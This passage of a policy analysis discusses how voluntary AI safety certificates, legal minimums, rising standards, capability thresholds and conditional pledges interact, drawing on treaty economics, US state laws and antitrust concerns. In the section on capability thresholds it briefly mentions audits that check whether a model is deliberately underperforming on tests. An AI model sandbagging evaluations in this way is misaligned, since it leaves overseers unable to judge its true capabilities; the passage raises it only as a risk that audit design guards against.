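The running example shows that when the aim is simply to reduce risk, a law and a voluntary standard can achieve more together than either does alone. A voluntary standard of 0.5 alone produces a total improvement of 0.25, and a law that requires 0.2 of everyone produces 0.20. Together they produce 0.29. Only 30% of developers take the certificate, compared with 50% without the law, because buyers now pay extra only for improvement beyond the legal minimum. A fall in sign-ups after a new law therefore doesn't mean the certificate has failed.

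In California, SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and SB 813 lets them add a voluntary audit. A companion law, AB 1405, prohibits anyone outside a state register from offering AI audits, according to Transparency Coalition. Illinois has set a higher legal minimum by requiring annual audits from 2028, with rules on access to the results and their publication. A voluntary certificate there will have to offer more than that, such as continuous monitoring. Virginia's legislators have asked for recommendations on licensing verifiers and may consider a bill in early 2027.

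Voluntary audits can also help prepare for a higher legal minimum by giving verifiers practice. If a state required deep audits before enough people could do them, many would be done superficially. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to assess AI.

The arrangement fails if developers stop at the minimum. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* argues that companies already aim only for compliance because nobody rewards them for more. California's voluntary level is vulnerable to this because an audit brings so little legal benefit.

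### Standards that rise over time

A scheme can also avoid choosing between strictness and sign-ups by starting with an easy standard and tightening it on a published timetable. This makes sense if compliance gets easier with practice, or if nobody can yet carry out the stricter checks, as with levels 3 and 4 of the audit proposal. A sponsor might also hope that companies will find leaving more embarrassing than never joining.

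Unless developers lose something by leaving, though, the timetable achieves little. In the running example, a developer with a unit cost of 0.6 gains 0.04 a year at a standard of 0.2 but would lose 0.05 a year at 0.5, so it joins at the low standard and leaves when the standard rises to 0.5. Total improvement in the early period is only 0.16 a year, compared with 0.25 if the scheme had started at 0.5.

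If leaving would cost this developer 0.1 a year in lost business, it would stay once the standard became stricter. But it can read the timetable before joining, and if the easy period is short, it will see that joining would leave it worse off. Publishing the timetable therefore deters some of the developers that the sponsor hoped to keep. Hiding it might get them to join and stay this time, but they would be warier of the next scheme.

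Canadian forest companies withdrew support from the Forest Stewardship Council after its standards became stricter. Leaving is easier when there is a rival label, such as Green Globes, which offered faster and cheaper certification than LEED. Yet Fischer and Lyon cite research suggesting that both the Council and its industry rival tightened their American standards between 2008 and 2013, perhaps because consumers wanted stricter ones. Standards can apparently rise despite competition if the reward for meeting them also rises.

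Members may also stay and vote against stricter rules. Gilligan describes a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that shows why the order of joining matters. If eleven countries with different levels of ambition all join and vote on a common standard, the majority settles on what the sixth most ambitious wants. If only the five most ambitious join, they settle on what the third wants, which is stricter. This is an argument for letting the most ambitious developers found a scheme, but each reluctant newcomer with a vote then lowers the standard. A sponsor can avoid this by leaving the timetable to an independent body.

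*A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also gives some support to starting small. In its model of climate treaties, membership can begin low and grow large, and narrow, demanding agreements last longer than broad, undemanding ones.

With AI, even a rising standard can fall behind. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. If a scheme tightens its rules once a year and models become much more dangerous every few months, members could meet every deadline while total risk rises. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute sets out a more flexible plan to develop voluntary best practice with companies now, which could inform formal standards later. These practices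 can change quickly, but developers can ignore them until they become a standard.

### Requirements tied to capability

A scheme can tighten its requirements when a model reaches a certain level of capability instead of on a certain date. The rules are then strict for a few developers and light for the rest. This also deals with the weakness in Fischer and Lyon's tiers, because a developer with a very capable model can't choose the easy tier.

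The threshold can be fixed or relative to the best models. Brundage and colleagues suggest a relative one, where the "most advanced" group might, for example, include any company that had produced a system in the past year within three months of the best at the time. This keeps the strict group small as the field advances. But a model doesn't become safer when others overtake it. The developer of the leading open-weight model, which is about three months behind the frontier, would be roughly at the edge of the strict group.

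A fixed threshold, such as the ability to create working attacks on a well-defended browser, would apply to every developer whose models reached it, however late. The strict group would grow, and might come to include developers that never wanted strict rules. In a voluntary scheme, those developers could leave just before their models reached the threshold, so the scheme would need some reward or penalty to keep them in.

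Gilligan's bargaining gives the lightest duties to the most reluctant member, while a capability threshold gives the heaviest to the developer with the most capable model. The two conflict when that developer is also the most reluctant. A voluntary scheme can't impose the heavy duties in that case and may have to accept the light ones.

Someone also has to measure capability, and developers benefit from a low result. The State of AI criticises a case in which OpenAI wrote the safety framework, set the threshold, ran the tests and announced the result. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework as the first model it governed neared release. A level 2 audit would help, since the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by using revenue and spending instead. These are easier to check, but using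 them would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer that would accept a strict standard only if its rivals did too can make a conditional pledge. The developer's obligations begin when enough developers, or certain named ones, have made the same pledge. Treaties often contain a similar rule, called a minimum-participation clause, under which the treaty takes effect only after a set number of countries have ratified it.

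In the earlier example of ten identical countries, only three would sign an ambitious treaty. Suppose instead that a treaty requires each country to cut 10 units, but only if all ten join. With the same benefits and costs as before, each country would gain 50 overall, compared with 9.5 without a treaty. No country can benefit from the others' cuts without making its own, so all ten have a reason to sign.

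Gilligan's model relies on the same rule. The heaviest polluter would be better off outside a treaty among the other four than inside a treaty of five, and it joins only because no treaty takes effect without it.

If the clause requires fewer than all ten countries to join, some will try to stay out. With a threshold of nine, the country left out would gain 90.5, while each member would gain 41. Every country would therefore prefer to be the one left out, and they might all wait for the others to join.

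But requiring every country to sign gives the last one great bargaining power. Once nine countries have signed, each of them would gain 40.5 from the tenth signature, so the last country can demand easier terms. It may also doubt that the others would abandon the treaty without it, since they would still gain 41 each by dropping the clause and going ahead as nine.

That doubt is smaller in an AI race, where a developer that slows down alone may lose the lead, so its threat to withdraw is believable. Conditional pledges therefore work better for delays than for security measures, which slow a developer down less. The condition should name the rivals that are close enough to overtake the members.

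A pledge that takes effect only if every close rival joins may never take effect. If American companies made their pledges depend on Chinese developers, one refusal in either country could leave all of them unbound. A company that expected this could sign a very strict pledge and never have to follow it. A sponsor can reduce the problem by making basic requirements apply at once and leaving only the costly delays conditional.

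Conditional pledges also raise questions under antitrust law, which generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or hold back products. A company can decide on its own to delay a model, but a promise to delay only if four named rivals do the same looks much more like an agreement between competitors, even if the purpose is safety. A shared security test is probably easier to defend, because the companies can still compete on how fast they develop and release models.

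A government could reduce the legal risk by setting the terms itself or granting an exemption, though that may be politically difficult. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to pass AI safety and transparency laws without shielding the leading companies from competition. Chen worries that the largest developers will write rules whose costs they can absorb but smaller rivals can't. An exemption would be easier to justify if it covered only specific safety measures, an outside body wrote the terms, and small developers with less capable models faced only light requirements.
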